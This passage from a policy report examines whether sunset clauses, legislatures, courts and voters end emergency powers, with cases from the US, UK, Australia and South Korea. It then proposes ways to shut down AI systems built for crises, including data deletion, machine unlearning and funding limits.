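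The power without an expiry date is the only one of the three that Congress never narrowed. Three laws are too few to prove that the dates made the difference, and Congress may be more reluctant to limit a war than a search for records. But the dates are a plausible explanation, because Congress added major limits to the two surveillance powers when the government needed them renewed.

### Britain's Coronavirus Act

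Parliament passed the UK's Coronavirus Act in four sitting days in March 2020. Its temporary provisions had a two-year limit, and MPs also had to vote every six months on whether to continue them. MPs voted to continue them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. In October 2021 the motion passed without a count.

MPs could not reject individual provisions in these votes. An MP who objected to the power to detain people who might be infectious would also have had to vote against the Act's help with sick pay. This probably made the majorities larger, though most MPs also thought the pandemic still justified the Act.

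Most of the Act's temporary provisions expired in March 2022, at the two-year limit. Ministers had ended some earlier and extended a few for up to six months. The expiry dates worked, but they were not tested hard, because by then the government wanted to end its Covid-19 restrictions anyway.

Ministers also made most of England's lockdown rules under a separate law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which has no expiry date. The individual regulations ended, but ministers can still make new ones under the 1984 Act. A sunset clause in an emergency law does little to limit the executive if the strongest powers are in an older, permanent law.

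### Counterterrorism laws in Britain and Australia

Britain's experience with temporary counterterrorism laws is longer and less encouraging. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Act was meant to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for about 26 years, until a permanent law took its place.

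In 2005 Parliament introduced control orders, which let the government restrict the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects without a trial. It renewed them every year until 2011, when it replaced them with somewhat milder restrictions called TPIMs (terrorism prevention and investigation measures). The power to impose TPIMs needs renewal only every five years. In the invented example, voting every five years instead of every year raised a power's chance of lasting ten years from 35 to 90 percent, though part of that increase came from a higher chance of renewal at each vote.

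Parliament extended the TPIM powers in 2016 and again in 2021, to 13 December 2026. The government rarely uses them. Two notices were in force at the end of November 2025, with no new ones in the previous three months, according to Jarvis's (2026) quarterly report to Parliament, *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures*. Even so, Parliament broadened the TPIM law's definition of weapons in 2026, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 counter terrorism and national security factsheet*. Amending a law in the year it is due to lapse suggests that ministers expected to renew it.

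A sunset clause worked much better for detention before charge. After MPs defeated Tony Blair's plan for 90 days, Parliament set the limit at 28 days and required it to be renewed at least once a year. Parliament kept renewing it until a new coalition government let it lapse in January 2011, and the maximum returned to 14 days.

The police had not held anyone for more than 14 days since 2007, so the government gave up little in practice. But the sunset clause still made the power easier to end, because the new government only had to let it expire. A repeal would have needed a bill, time in Parliament and a minister willing to be blamed if something went wrong.

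In Australia, a 2003 law let the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, compel people to answer questions and detain them for questioning, even if they were not suspects. The law had a three-year limit, but in 2006 parliament extended it for ten years. ASIO never used the detention power. After further extensions, parliament passed a law in 2020 that repealed the detention power and expanded the questioning power.

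In 2005 Australia also introduced control orders and preventative detention, powers that were due to expire after ten years. Parliament extended them in 2014, a year before that deadline, as part of a large law about Australians who had gone to fight in Syria and Iraq. A new danger thus prolonged powers that the government had obtained for an earlier one.

The Australian legal scholars Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams concluded in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012) that these clauses had done little to produce serious review. Parliament considered the 2014 extension alongside many urgent new measures, which supports their conclusion. A long time limit does not guarantee careful review if the government can renew early, when the public is most afraid.

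Sunset clauses seem to work best when the authorities have little use for a power and a new majority has no reason to defend it. The TPIM powers show that the first condition is not enough by itself. The lapse of Section 702 shows that even a power the agencies value highly can expire, at least formally, if renewing it requires votes from an opposition that distrusts the government.

### Do expiry dates help harsh laws to pass?

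A sunset clause may help create the power it is supposed to limit. A legislator who would reject permanent surveillance might accept two years of it, and then find it hard to vote against renewal because an attack might follow.

Suppose a permanent version of a power has a 40 percent chance of passing, while a temporary version with yearly votes has an 80 percent chance. With the survival rates used earlier, the permanent version has a 24 percent chance of being in force after ten years (0.40 × 0.60). The temporary version has a 28 percent chance (0.80 × 0.35), even though the yearly votes often end the power once it is law. If the votes came only every five years, the temporary version's chance would be 72 percent.

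The result reverses if the permanent version would almost certainly have passed. If it had a 95 percent chance of passing and the version with yearly votes were certain to pass, the permanent version would have a 57 percent chance of being in force after ten years, and the version with yearly votes would have a 35 percent chance. The objection therefore depends on what legislators would have done without the expiry date.

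Just after an attack, legislators would often have passed the law even without an expiry date. Only one member of Congress voted against the 2001 authorization for force, which had no expiry date. Only one senator voted against the Patriot Act, and the president's negotiators had strongly opposed its expiry dates. They would have had less reason to oppose them if they had thought the act needed them to pass.

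The objection is stronger when legislators have had time to calm down. France's parliament first approved both the main measures of its 2017 security law and its AI cameras as trials. It later made the security measures permanent and extended the camera trial. Some members might well have voted against either one if it had been proposed as permanent from the start, though nobody can know how many.

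Legislators can also give up too much by accepting an expiry date instead of limits on the power itself. British MPs got both when they cut the proposed maximum detention period from 90 days to 28 and required regular votes to renew it. The 28-day maximum lapsed within five years.

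## Who can end an emergency: legislatures, courts and voters

An expiry date does little if the executive can renew an emergency alone, as the American president can, so someone else has to end it. A legislature can do so within hours if a simple majority is enough, as South Korea's did in 2024. The US Congress has almost no chance of ending an emergency that the president wants to continue. Courts usually leave the emergency in place and stop particular uses of it. Voters have ended several emergencies, but only after years. None of this evidence involves AI.

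### The American law of 1976

In 1973 a special committee of the US Senate found four national emergencies still in force. Franklin Roosevelt declared one in 1933 over a banking crisis, Harry Truman declared another during the Korean War, and Richard Nixon declared the other two, as Little recounts in an article for History.com. Presidents could still use emergency statutes based on crises that had ended long before.

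While the committee worked, Congress was also learning about the Watergate scandal, the bombing of Cambodia and COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret campaign against political groups. These discoveries made members more willing to re-examine what they had let presidents do. In 1976 they passed the National Emergencies Act, which ended the four emergencies and set rules for new ones. A president must announce an emergency publicly, and it lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The Act also let Congress end an emergency at any time by a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president.

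In the same decade, Congress also limited the executive through the War Powers Resolution in 1973, laws on privacy and on withholding public money in 1974, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. Presidents have disputed some of these limits and Congress has loosened others, but the laws have not been repealed. That supports Posner and Vermeule's view that executive power can fall as well as rise, although the power to end an emergency by simple majority lasted only seven years.

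### How Congress lost its check

In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can change people's legal rights only if both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president, who can veto it. The case concerned Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student who had overstayed his visa. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the House of Representatives reversed the suspension by its own vote, using a power that immigration law gave it.

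A concurrent resolution ending an emergency passes both chambers but does not go to the president, so most lawyers assumed it was now invalid too. In 1985 Congress changed the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes, a simple majority is 218 representatives and 51 senators, while overriding a veto takes 290 and 67. A president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of just 34 senators.

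Congress tested the new procedure in 2019. After it repeatedly refused Donald Trump the money he had requested for a wall on the Mexican border, he declared a national emergency in February that let him use military construction funds. He told reporters, "I didn't need to do this. But I'd rather do it much faster." Both chambers voted twice to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. The House voted 248 to 181 to override the first veto, 38 votes short of the two-thirds needed, and the Senate voted 53 to 36 to override the second, seven votes short.

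According to Weitzman's *Back to Good*, Trump moved $3.6 billion from 127 military construction projects to the border wall, and took another $7.2 billion from the defence budget the following year. The majority in Congress had refused the money and then voted twice against the emergency, but failed to end it.

Weitzman argues that Congress gave up too much after *Chadha*. On a narrower reading, the ruling applies only to vetoes of regulatory decisions, such as a deportation, and Congress can still use a concurrent resolution for a political judgement, such as whether an emergency exists. This division would be sensible, since Congress created the president's power to declare emergencies. But Weitzman concedes that the Supreme Court would probably reject this reading, so it offers little practical help.

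Congress was able to end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023 because President Joe Biden signed the resolution. He had already planned to end it that May, so Congress brought the date forward by about a month.

### Fifty-one emergencies

The United States had 51 national emergencies in force on 5 November 2026, according to a Brennan Center count cited in EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The oldest dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Congress had passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 partly because the four emergencies then in force seemed too many.

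The number of emergencies is a poor measure of the problem, because one broad domestic emergency could matter more than forty sanctions programmes. Most of these emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals, and few Americans notice them. But a single declaration can give the president access to more than 130 statutory provisions, some of which cover communications, bank accounts and transport inside the country.

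The yearly renewals show that an expiry date can be a weak limit when the executive controls it. According to the Brennan Center's running list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, one of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018. Barack Obama had renewed it early, in January 2017, and Trump did not renew it until March 2018, but the government carried on despite the lapse. Another emergency protects a development fund for Iraq. Obama ended its main provisions in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it again in May 2026.

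Trump has also used emergency powers more often at home. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) counts presidential orders and proclamations that mention an emergency, excluding those based on the economic powers act used for sanctions. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued about as many as any other recent president did in four or eight years. This is a crude measure, and Diamond works for a legal centre that opposes the administration's energy policy, but the increase is too large for either problem to explain.

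### South Korea, 3 December 2024

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or comparable emergency. He must lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands that he do so.

South Korean President Yoon Suk-yeol announced martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, although there was no war or uprising. He accused the opposition, which held 192 of the National Assembly's 300 seats, of paralysing the government and sympathising with North Korea. A military order banned all political activity. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Yoon's side also told the army to seize the Assembly and Central Election Commission buildings and to stop parliament from working.

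Police closed the gates of the Assembly, so members, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed over the fence. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, appealed for help in a live video on his way there. Thousands of people gathered outside, and some stood in front of military vehicles. Special forces arrived by helicopter and broke windows to get in. Parliamentary staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers.

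At about 1 a.m., 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law, and none voted against. The troops began to leave, and Yoon lifted martial law at about 4:30 a.m., six hours after he had announced it.

The soldiers could have cleared the chamber before the vote. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the members out and that he did not carry out the order. Yoon denied giving it. Another officer told reinforcements to stop before they reached the building. The Constitutional Court later attributed the quick vote to the resistance of citizens and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

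The simple-majority rule was necessary but not enough, because members also had to get into the building and stay there for about an hour. The vote made it easier for soldiers to refuse orders, since anyone who carried on afterwards would have been defying a clear constitutional command. Such refusals are a form of the bureaucratic friction that Rozenshtein expects AI to weaken.

Yoon's impeachment gives a rough idea of how long the Assembly might have taken to end martial law under a two-thirds rule. Impeaching a South Korean president takes 200 votes. The first attempt, on 7 December, failed because most of Yoon's party stayed away and only 195 members voted. The second passed on 14 December with 204. The Assembly thus needed eleven days and two attempts to reach two-thirds, even though Yoon was unpopular and had just sent soldiers into its building. Eleven days of martial law would have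 given him time to arrest the people counting the votes.

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. It found that there had been no emergency as the constitution requires and that he had ignored the required procedure. Lee won the presidential election that June. In February 2026 a Seoul trial court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. Courts have also convicted senior officials who helped him. The next president who considers martial law will know about Yoon's sentence, which may deter abuse more than the rule that stopped him.

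### American states after Covid-19

Every American governor used sweeping emergency powers in the pandemic, and many state legislatures then took some of those powers away. In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, Schwab counts fifteen states that restricted their governors by law, including Texas, Florida, New York and Ohio. In a sixteenth, Michigan, a court did so at the legislature's request. About 43 percent of the American population lives in these states.

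Some of the laws set time limits as short as ten days, after which the legislature must approve an extension. Others forbid particular emergency measures, such as closing businesses, restricting religious gatherings or changing gun rules.

In almost a third of the states, the governor ended up with less power than if the crisis had never happened, so the share of the added powers retained was negative. For example, if a governor had 10 special powers before the pandemic, 50 at the peak and 8 afterwards, the share retained is (8 − 10) / (50 − 10), or minus 5 percent. This result is hard to reconcile with Higgs's ratchet theory.

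Pennsylvania's legislature had the same problem as Congress. It voted to end the governor's emergency in 2020, but the state's highest court ruled that he could veto the resolution, and the legislature could not override him. It then proposed an amendment to the state constitution, which a governor cannot veto, and voters approved it in May 2021. Emergencies in Pennsylvania now end after 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and the legislature can end one sooner by a simple majority.

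Schwab thinks the states overcorrected. He distinguishes limits that make a governor more accountable from limits that leave the state unable to respond, and puts most of the new laws in the second group. In his example, tornadoes hit Kentucky and crack a dam. The governor's orders expire after thirty days unless a part-time legislature returns to extend them. If it doesn't, the state's work may stall, and so may federal help, because the federal government in practice expects a state to have a declaration in force. He also objects that gerrymandered legislatures, elected by a minority of voters, took power from governors elected statewide.

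The Kentucky example is persuasive about recovery work, which often lasts far longer than a month, but less so about lockdowns, where a month is long enough for legislators to meet and vote. Schwab's complaint about gerrymandering doesn't fit Pennsylvania, his most extreme case, because a statewide majority approved the change. He used to be general counsel there, so he knows the subject well, but from the executive's side. He leaves to future research whether the new laws have made disaster responses worse.

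His alternatives still deserve serious consideration. An emergency could automatically call the legislature into session, even during a recess. Legislators could cancel or change a single order without ending everything else, which British MPs could not do under the Coronavirus Act. The governor would also have to report more about how the powers were used.

### What courts will and won't review

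American courts rarely review whether a declared emergency is real, often because they consider this a political question, which the constitution leaves to elected officials. They are more willing to review whether a statute allows the president's actions. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the constitution itself gives presidents emergency powers, but it has rejected the idea that an emergency lets them defy a valid act of Congress, as the Brennan Center explains.

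The Court's ruling on Trump's tariffs followed this approach. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over the trade deficit and other matters, and imposed tariffs on most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat". On 20 February 2026, the Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

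Trump ended those tariffs by an order dated the same day as the ruling, but they had been in force for about a year by then. He also announced a new global tariff under a 1974 trade law, which caps such tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days unless Congress extends them. This was a real loss for the executive, because the power it had been using had no ceiling or end date.

The Court did not decide whether the trade deficit was an emergency, and the president kept his power to impose sanctions. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation points out in *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026) that the ruling also leaves open whether a president could use the same Act for quotas or embargoes. It adds that presidents risk little by trying, since a declaration takes effect immediately and courts are slow. Biden's plan to cancel more than $400 billion of student debt is an exception, because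 the Court struck it down before it took effect.

Courts can check a president's actions against a statute only if the statute sets a limit. Diamond describes nearly 100 provisions that a president can use as soon as any national emergency exists, with no further condition. On his first day back in office, Trump declared an energy emergency over insufficient supply. Federal agencies have used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews, but the administration has also tried to block wind farms, which suggests that the shortage was a pretext. Trump also used the declaration to waive limits in the Defense Production Act on directing investment in industry. The only condition for that waiver is a declared emergency, so a judge who won't question the emergency has nothing else to review.

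Diamond wants courts to take a "harder look" when an administration has a record of acting in bad faith, with evidence hearings and access to internal documents. Courts have rejected an administration's stated reasons before. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the official reason for it was contrived. A judge Trump had appointed stopped him from taking control of National Guard troops in Oregon, finding that his reasons were "simply untethered to facts".

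Chachko, who with Linos had defended some transformative uses of emergency power, suggests a narrower rule in a post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. If a specific statute would normally govern what the president wants to do, courts should presume that he cannot use a broad emergency statute to avoid it. Tariffs are a good example, since Congress has passed several detailed laws on them. Judges could apply this rule without deciding whether the emergency was real or the president sincere, so it would probably be easier to get them to adopt than the broader one. It would not help with the energy waiver, which Congress explicitly wrote for emergencies.

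Courts elsewhere have sometimes gone further. A South Korean court ruled on whether there was an emergency, and an Israeli court narrowed the Shin Bet's phone tracking during the pandemic.

### Unlawful declarations

Governments sometimes break their own constitutions when they declare an emergency. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations around the world and identified 115 (about 13 percent) as unlawful. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones.

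They also found that declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where the constitution required a second chamber of the legislature to approve them, though one would expect an additional check to reduce abuse.

Part of the explanation may be mechanical, because each added requirement is another one that a government can break. Suppose a government skips any required vote 10 percent of the time. If it needs one vote, 10 percent of its declarations are unlawful. If it needs two and skips each independently, 19 percent are unlawful, even though it is no more likely to skip any given vote. A government may also bypass a second chamber because it expects to lose there, which would mean the check was a real constraint. Or two votes may take too long during a flood.

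None of these explanations is a reason to abolish the second vote. A declaration that skips a required vote is at least visibly unlawful, which gives courts, soldiers and officials a reason to resist it. Without the requirement, the same declaration would be legal and perhaps just as harmful. The finding is a reason not to assume that a longer list of approvals makes a constitution safer, and it fits the weak connection between constitutional texts and what governments do.

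### Voters

Elections have ended emergencies that legislatures and courts left in place. Biden won the 2020 election and ended the border emergency on his first day in office. Hungary's rule by decree stopped within weeks of a change of government.

| Emergency measure | Who stopped it | How long it had lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Martial law in South Korea | Legislature, by simple majority | 6 hours |
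| Trump's emergency tariffs | Supreme Court | About 1 year |
| US border emergency of 2019 | Voters, through a new president | 23 months |
| US Covid-19 emergency | Congress, with the president's signature | 37 months |
| Hungary's rule by decree | Voters, through a new government | About 6 years, with short gaps |
| Roosevelt's banking emergency | Congress, by a new law | 43 years |

These cases are all successes, so they show how fast each body can act but not how often it does. Voters are slow because they have to wait for an election, and they judge a government's whole record, of which the emergency may be a small part. They also may not want the emergency to end. Salvadorans re-elected Nayib Bukele in 2024 with more than 80 percent of the vote, two years into his state of emergency.

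A later election can bring back an emergency that an earlier one ended. Trump reinstated the border emergency on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, without needing a new law. Pennsylvania's voters achieved a more durable result by changing the rule itself.

The November 2026 election gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. They will be able to pass resolutions ending Trump's emergencies, but their majorities will be well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Unless many Republicans join them, the emergencies will continue for as long as he wants, probably until the next presidential term in January 2029.

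### The reforms on offer in late 2026

The main American proposals would all reverse the default rule, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to continue it. The ARTICLE ONE Act would end a declaration after 30 days unless majorities in both chambers vote to continue it. Its sponsors came from both parties, according to Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained*, and the Brennan Center has recommended the same 30-day limit to the Senate.

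Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin would allow even less time. Somin's *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), as summarised by EconoTimes, would limit a declaration to 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress was in session. Actions under the economic powers act would expire after 30 or 60 days unless extended, and courts could examine whether the threat was unusual and extraordinary. According to their abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Braver and Somin think neither legislation nor tougher judges would be enough alone, so they want Congress and the courts to act together.

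At present a president needs the support of 34 senators to keep an emergency going. Under these proposals to reverse the default, he would need a majority in both chambers, and either chamber could end the emergency by doing nothing. Trump's border emergency would have lapsed within weeks.

Ten days, however, is very short if an attack or an epidemic prevents Congress from meeting. Unless Congress gave extensions a fast track, 41 senators could also block one by filibuster in a real crisis. Schwab's automatic sessions would address the first problem and a guaranteed vote the second. Thirty days seems safer, since the worst recent abuses lasted for months or years.

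Sanctions are harder to reform. The ACLU of Tennessee notes that a committee amended one version of the bill to exempt the economic powers act, and calls the bill merely a first step. Such an exemption would leave most of the 51 emergencies and the statute used for the tariffs unchanged. Without it, Congress would have to vote regularly on dozens of sanctions programmes, and would probably renew them as a group with little debate. It would be better to move old programmes, such as the one on Iran, into ordinary law and keep emergency powers for new threats.

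A new default would matter most under divided government, which is common in the United States. When the president's party controls Congress, the votes could become as routine as El Salvador's.

The president can veto the reform too, which is the immediate obstacle. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation reports that committees in both chambers approved the ARTICLE ONE Act in late 2024 with only one vote against it, but that by May 2026 nobody had reintroduced it in the current Congress. Diamond sees almost no chance of legislation while Trump is in office. Congress could try to get around this by having the new rule start with the next presidency. Trump would lose nothing by signing it, and neither party could be sure whose president it would bind.

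## Making AI crisis systems end with the emergency

When an emergency law lapses or a court strikes it down, officials still have the data, software and contracts they acquired under it, so ending an AI system requires separate rules. The best-tested rule is a legal duty to delete the data, with a regulator checking the result. Australia applied this rule in 2022 to its Covid-19 app, a database system that didn't use AI. There seems to be no public case of a government deleting, under outside supervision, a model trained on crisis data, and most of the other rules are still proposals.

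### Day 61

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down part of a country's electricity grid. The legislature authorizes the interior ministry to combine electricity meter readings, phone locations and card payments for 60 days. A company builds a system that links these records for 4 million households. Its model estimates which homes have lost power and need help, and flags unusual movements near substations. The electricity comes back after three weeks, and nobody asks to renew the authorization.

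On day 61 the ministry may no longer collect or combine the records, but it still has:

- the merged file, its backups and the extracts it sent to regional offices
- the model, which engineers trained on that file
- a three-year contract with the supplier
- forty analysts who know how to use the system
- two new uses: the tax office can spot undeclared rental income, and the police can see whose phones were near a burglary.

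The power companies, phone companies and banks held their own records before the attack and still do. During the emergency, the ministry merged those records into one file, which shows when people are at home, where they go and what they buy. Deleting the file would separate the records again, but the ministry could rebuild it within days if it kept its connections to the companies.

The sunset clause in this example worked perfectly, and everything on the list survived it.

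### Switching the system off

An expiry date can apply to emergency AI systems as well as to emergency powers. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) call for sunset clauses that automatically terminate these systems. They worry that tools such as contact-tracing apps and predictive policing will become routine once a crisis is over. They also want independent boards that can revoke a system's authorisation, compulsory public reporting, and laws that separate a temporary response from a permanent expansion. Their article is largely conceptual. It treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies, but the case for an expiry date doesn't depend on that idea.

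The law could make the grid system's software depend on a digital key that an outside body, such as the data protection authority, has to renew every week. Some commercial software licences already work this way. This would be safer than ordering the ministry to switch the software off, because the software would stop unless the outside body renewed the key.

Australia did something similar with COVIDSafe, an app that used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other. On 16 August 2022 the health department disconnected the app from the national data store and closed the portal that health officials used. It also issued an update, which it called a "dead" version of the app, telling people to uninstall it. On phones without the update, the app still looked active, but nothing it recorded could reach the data store.

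Switching off the grid system would stop the tax office and the police from using it, but the file and the model would still be on a server. The legislature could also renew the system along with the power, as legislatures usually have. How firm an expiry date is depends on who sets it, and in Australia the health minister did.

### Deleting the data

COVIDSafe is more useful as an example of deletion. In May 2020, within weeks of the app's launch, Parliament passed a law requiring the health department to delete all the app's data from the national store as soon as reasonably practicable after the end date. The department then had to inform the minister, the privacy regulator and the users. It deleted the store and every backup on 30 September 2022, 45 days after the end date.

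The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), then checked whether the department had met its duties. OAIC's *COVIDSafe Assessment 5* (2022) found that the department had met its duty to delete the data and partly met its duty to inform users. The OAIC had also audited how data was handled while the app was still running, and its *COVIDSafe Assessment 4* made three recommendations about retention and deletion. According to the OAIC, the commissioner, Angelene Falk, said afterwards that the law's protections had worked effectively.

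That verdict seems fair, but several details would matter more for the grid system. Australian archives law forbids officials to delete government records unless another law requires it. The health department took legal advice on how to reconcile its duties to keep records and to delete data, then deleted the personal data and kept the aggregate statistics. In a country with a similar archives law but no deletion statute, an official who wiped the grid file might be breaking the law.

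The audit also relied heavily on the department. With help from the accounting firm PwC, the regulator read documents the department supplied and interviewed its staff. This method works reasonably well for checking a cooperative agency but poorly for finding a copy that somebody wants to keep. If an auditor searched 100 of the interior ministry's 500 servers at random, the chance of finding a single hidden copy would be 20 percent. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest giving AI oversight bodies the power to compel disclosure. That would help, as would criminal penalties for keeping a copy.

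Some copies are kept openly. According to OAIC's *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2022*, three state and territory health authorities had put COVIDSafe data into their own paper or electronic records. The duty to delete data at the end of the programme covered the national store. A similar law for the grid system would miss the extracts in the regional offices.

The ministry could keep the merged file encrypted and let an outside body hold the key. Destroying the key would make every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten ones, but extracts that staff had already decrypted or printed would remain readable.

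COVIDSafe was also easy to give up. In about two years, it had found only 17 close contacts that health officials did not already know about, according to InnovationAus' *Controversial COVIDSafe app is finally scrapped*. No user who tested positive uploaded any data between mid-November 2021 and mid-May 2022. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023) adds that state and territory health officials did not use the portal in the last reporting period. The grid system would be a much harder test, because the tax office and the police would lose something they wanted.

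### What the model still holds

Deleting the merged file does not delete what the model learned from it. A model is a large set of numbers that training adjusts until its predictions fit the data. It can memorise some of the households' records, though it does not store them as a table, and someone may be able to recover the memorised records with carefully chosen queries.

Engineers call the removal of particular data from a trained model "machine unlearning". The most reliable method is to train the model again without those data, which can take a lot of computation. A method that takes less divides the data into, say, 20 parts and trains a small model on each. Removing one household's data then means retraining one small model, about 5 percent of the work. But a duty to delete everything collected in the emergency would affect all 20 parts, unless engineers had kept the emergency data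 in a separate part.

Approximate methods adjust the finished model without retraining it, and their results are hard to verify. An auditor can test whether the model is more confident about a household that was in the file than about similar households that were not. If it is, some trace of the data probably remains, but finding no difference doesn't prove that the data's influence is gone. Inspecting the finished model can't prove this either, because different sets of data can produce the same model. Proof has to come from records of how engineers trained the model and what they did to it afterwards.

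Unlearning also leaves much of the problem with emergency power unsolved, because it can protect privacy while letting the state keep an ability it acquired under that power. Even if engineers removed every trace of individual households, the model might still be able to detect patterns of electricity use that suggest an undeclared tenant. The tax office could then use it on meter readings obtained lawfully next year.

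For the grid system, deleting the whole model would be simpler. If engineers had started from an existing model, they could restore the version they saved before the attack. Either way, the law would have to name the model, its copies and any models trained on its outputs, since a duty to delete "data" might not cover them.

Regulators have already made companies delete AI models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' photos, after accusing it of misleading users about facial recognition. A government may find it harder to impose such an order on its own interior ministry, and it would face the same problem of finding every copy.

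### Money and new uses

The supplier's contract and the forty analysts need a different rule, because neither is data. The legislature could pay for the system from a separate budget that closes on day 60, and forbid the ministry from spending other money on it. The contract would have to end on the same date, with no termination penalty. The finance ministry and the national audit office could enforce this with powers they already have.

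Cutting funding can stop a system. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, an American programme, had forecast food shortages for nearly four decades and covered more than 30 countries. According to SAPEA, it shut down almost completely in early 2025 after US budget cuts, and aid organisations lost its warnings as food crises worsened.

Funding limits are less effective at ending data storage, which costs little, or the work of a supplier that charges almost nothing, as Palantir did for England's health service in March 2020. The law would also need to ban free services. The analysts would take their knowledge to other jobs, which is harmless in itself and would help if there were another attack.

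Banning new uses unless legislation authorizes them would address new uses by the tax office and the police. The statute would list the permitted purposes, such as restoring power and finding people in danger, and courts could exclude evidence obtained for any other purpose. Singapore's law on police use of contact-tracing data partly worked this way. One question in the Lawfare research agenda is whether Congress should go further and approve individual AI systems for particular functions.

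The ban leaves every item on the list in place, so it depends on the legislature continuing to refuse new uses. France's parliament has already widened the permitted uses of its AI cameras. But the tax office would have to argue for its new use in public, which is a real improvement over two agencies quietly agreeing to it.

### Logs and equal access

People can't object to a new use they don't know about. A decision log would record each search of the grid system, who made it, what the model recommended and what the official did. SAPEA lists access logs and records of where data came from among the basic requirements for crisis data. The log could also provide information for the automatic updates to legislators that O'Keefe and colleagues have raised as a possibility. They also ask whether another AI system could audit government AI without revealing secrets.

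Automatic updates would avoid the delays that are common with reporting duties. The Australian government published its first legally required report on COVIDSafe almost a year late, according to Information Age's *10m COVIDSafe app pings just 779 cases*. A committee with direct access to the log wouldn't have to wait for the ministry to report, but it would still need staff to read the log and a majority that wanted the information. An unread log would be an example of what Sania and colleagues call "symbolic safeguards", accountability procedures without meaningful enforcement.

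Logs also leave data behind after the emergency. A record that the police searched for a particular woman on day 40 is sensitive, but the legislature needs it after day 61 to find out what happened. The law could move the log from the ministry to the audit office and set a later date for deleting it.

Equal access would let local governments and courts use the same information as the ministry. A mayor could see the outage map and challenge the order in which districts got generators. A judge, with help from a court-appointed expert, could examine why the model had flagged a suspect. This would limit centralization during the 60 days, but it wouldn't shut the system down afterward.

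It could even make the system harder to end. Every town that downloads the merged file creates another copy to delete, which is how COVIDSafe data ended up in state and territory records. The ministry should therefore let towns and courts view results on a shared system without letting them export the underlying records.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would also let communities veto the use of an AI system in their area, much as some can reject a building project after an environmental review. A veto would be risky in the first days after an attack, because the areas left off the map could include people who need help. It makes more sense to let communities veto keeping the system after day 60.

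### Models built to follow the law

A law-following AI would refuse to carry out unlawful instructions. On day 61 it would reject the tax office's next request because its authority had ended. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether government systems could comply automatically with court orders, so that a judge could stop a search without relying on the ministry to obey.

Ordinary software can already enforce an end date by locking everyone out at midnight. Legal judgement would be useful in less obvious cases. Suppose the police ask on day 50 about a burglary at a depot where the power company keeps spare transformers. Their request might be part of protecting the grid, or it might be routine police work.

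Somebody has to tell the model how to interpret the law in such cases, and the executive can supply its own lawyers' interpretations. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that the US government increasingly uses opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel to protect legally doubtful actions. A model that accepted those opinions as law would permit such actions, but overruling them would mean making constitutional judgements that no voter or judge had authorised it to make. Rozenshtein treats law-following AI as the most ambitious of his institutional reforms and concedes that nobody has worked out how to teach a model what "following the law" means.

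Even a reliable version would stop only unlawful uses. If the legislature made the merged file permanent on day 59, the model would keep working. The ministry could also replace the model.

### Which rule deals with what

The table shows what each rule would do to the items left on day 61 if it worked as intended.

| Rule | Merged data | Model | Contract and staff | New uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
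| Expiry of the system | Stay, but unused | Stays, but unused | Continue | Stop |
| Deletion with outside checks | Gone, except for missed copies | Gone, if the law names it | Continue | Stop, unless the ministry rebuilds the file |
| Separate funding | Stay | Stays | End | Stop, unless another agency pays |
| Ban on new uses | Stay | Stays | Continue | Need a new law |
| Decision logs | Copies easier to trace | Use becomes visible | Continue | Become visible |
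| Equal access | More copies possible | Stays | Continue | Easier to challenge |
| Law-following model | Stay | Refuses unlawful requests | Continue | Stop if unlawful |

Deletion, separate funding and a ban on new uses would together cover the whole list, though no single rule would, and none of the three needs new technology. Logs would make all three easier to enforce. Law-following AI adds the least for now, because it is the least developed and the easiest for a determined ministry to avoid.

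### Rozenshtein's reforms and the European advice

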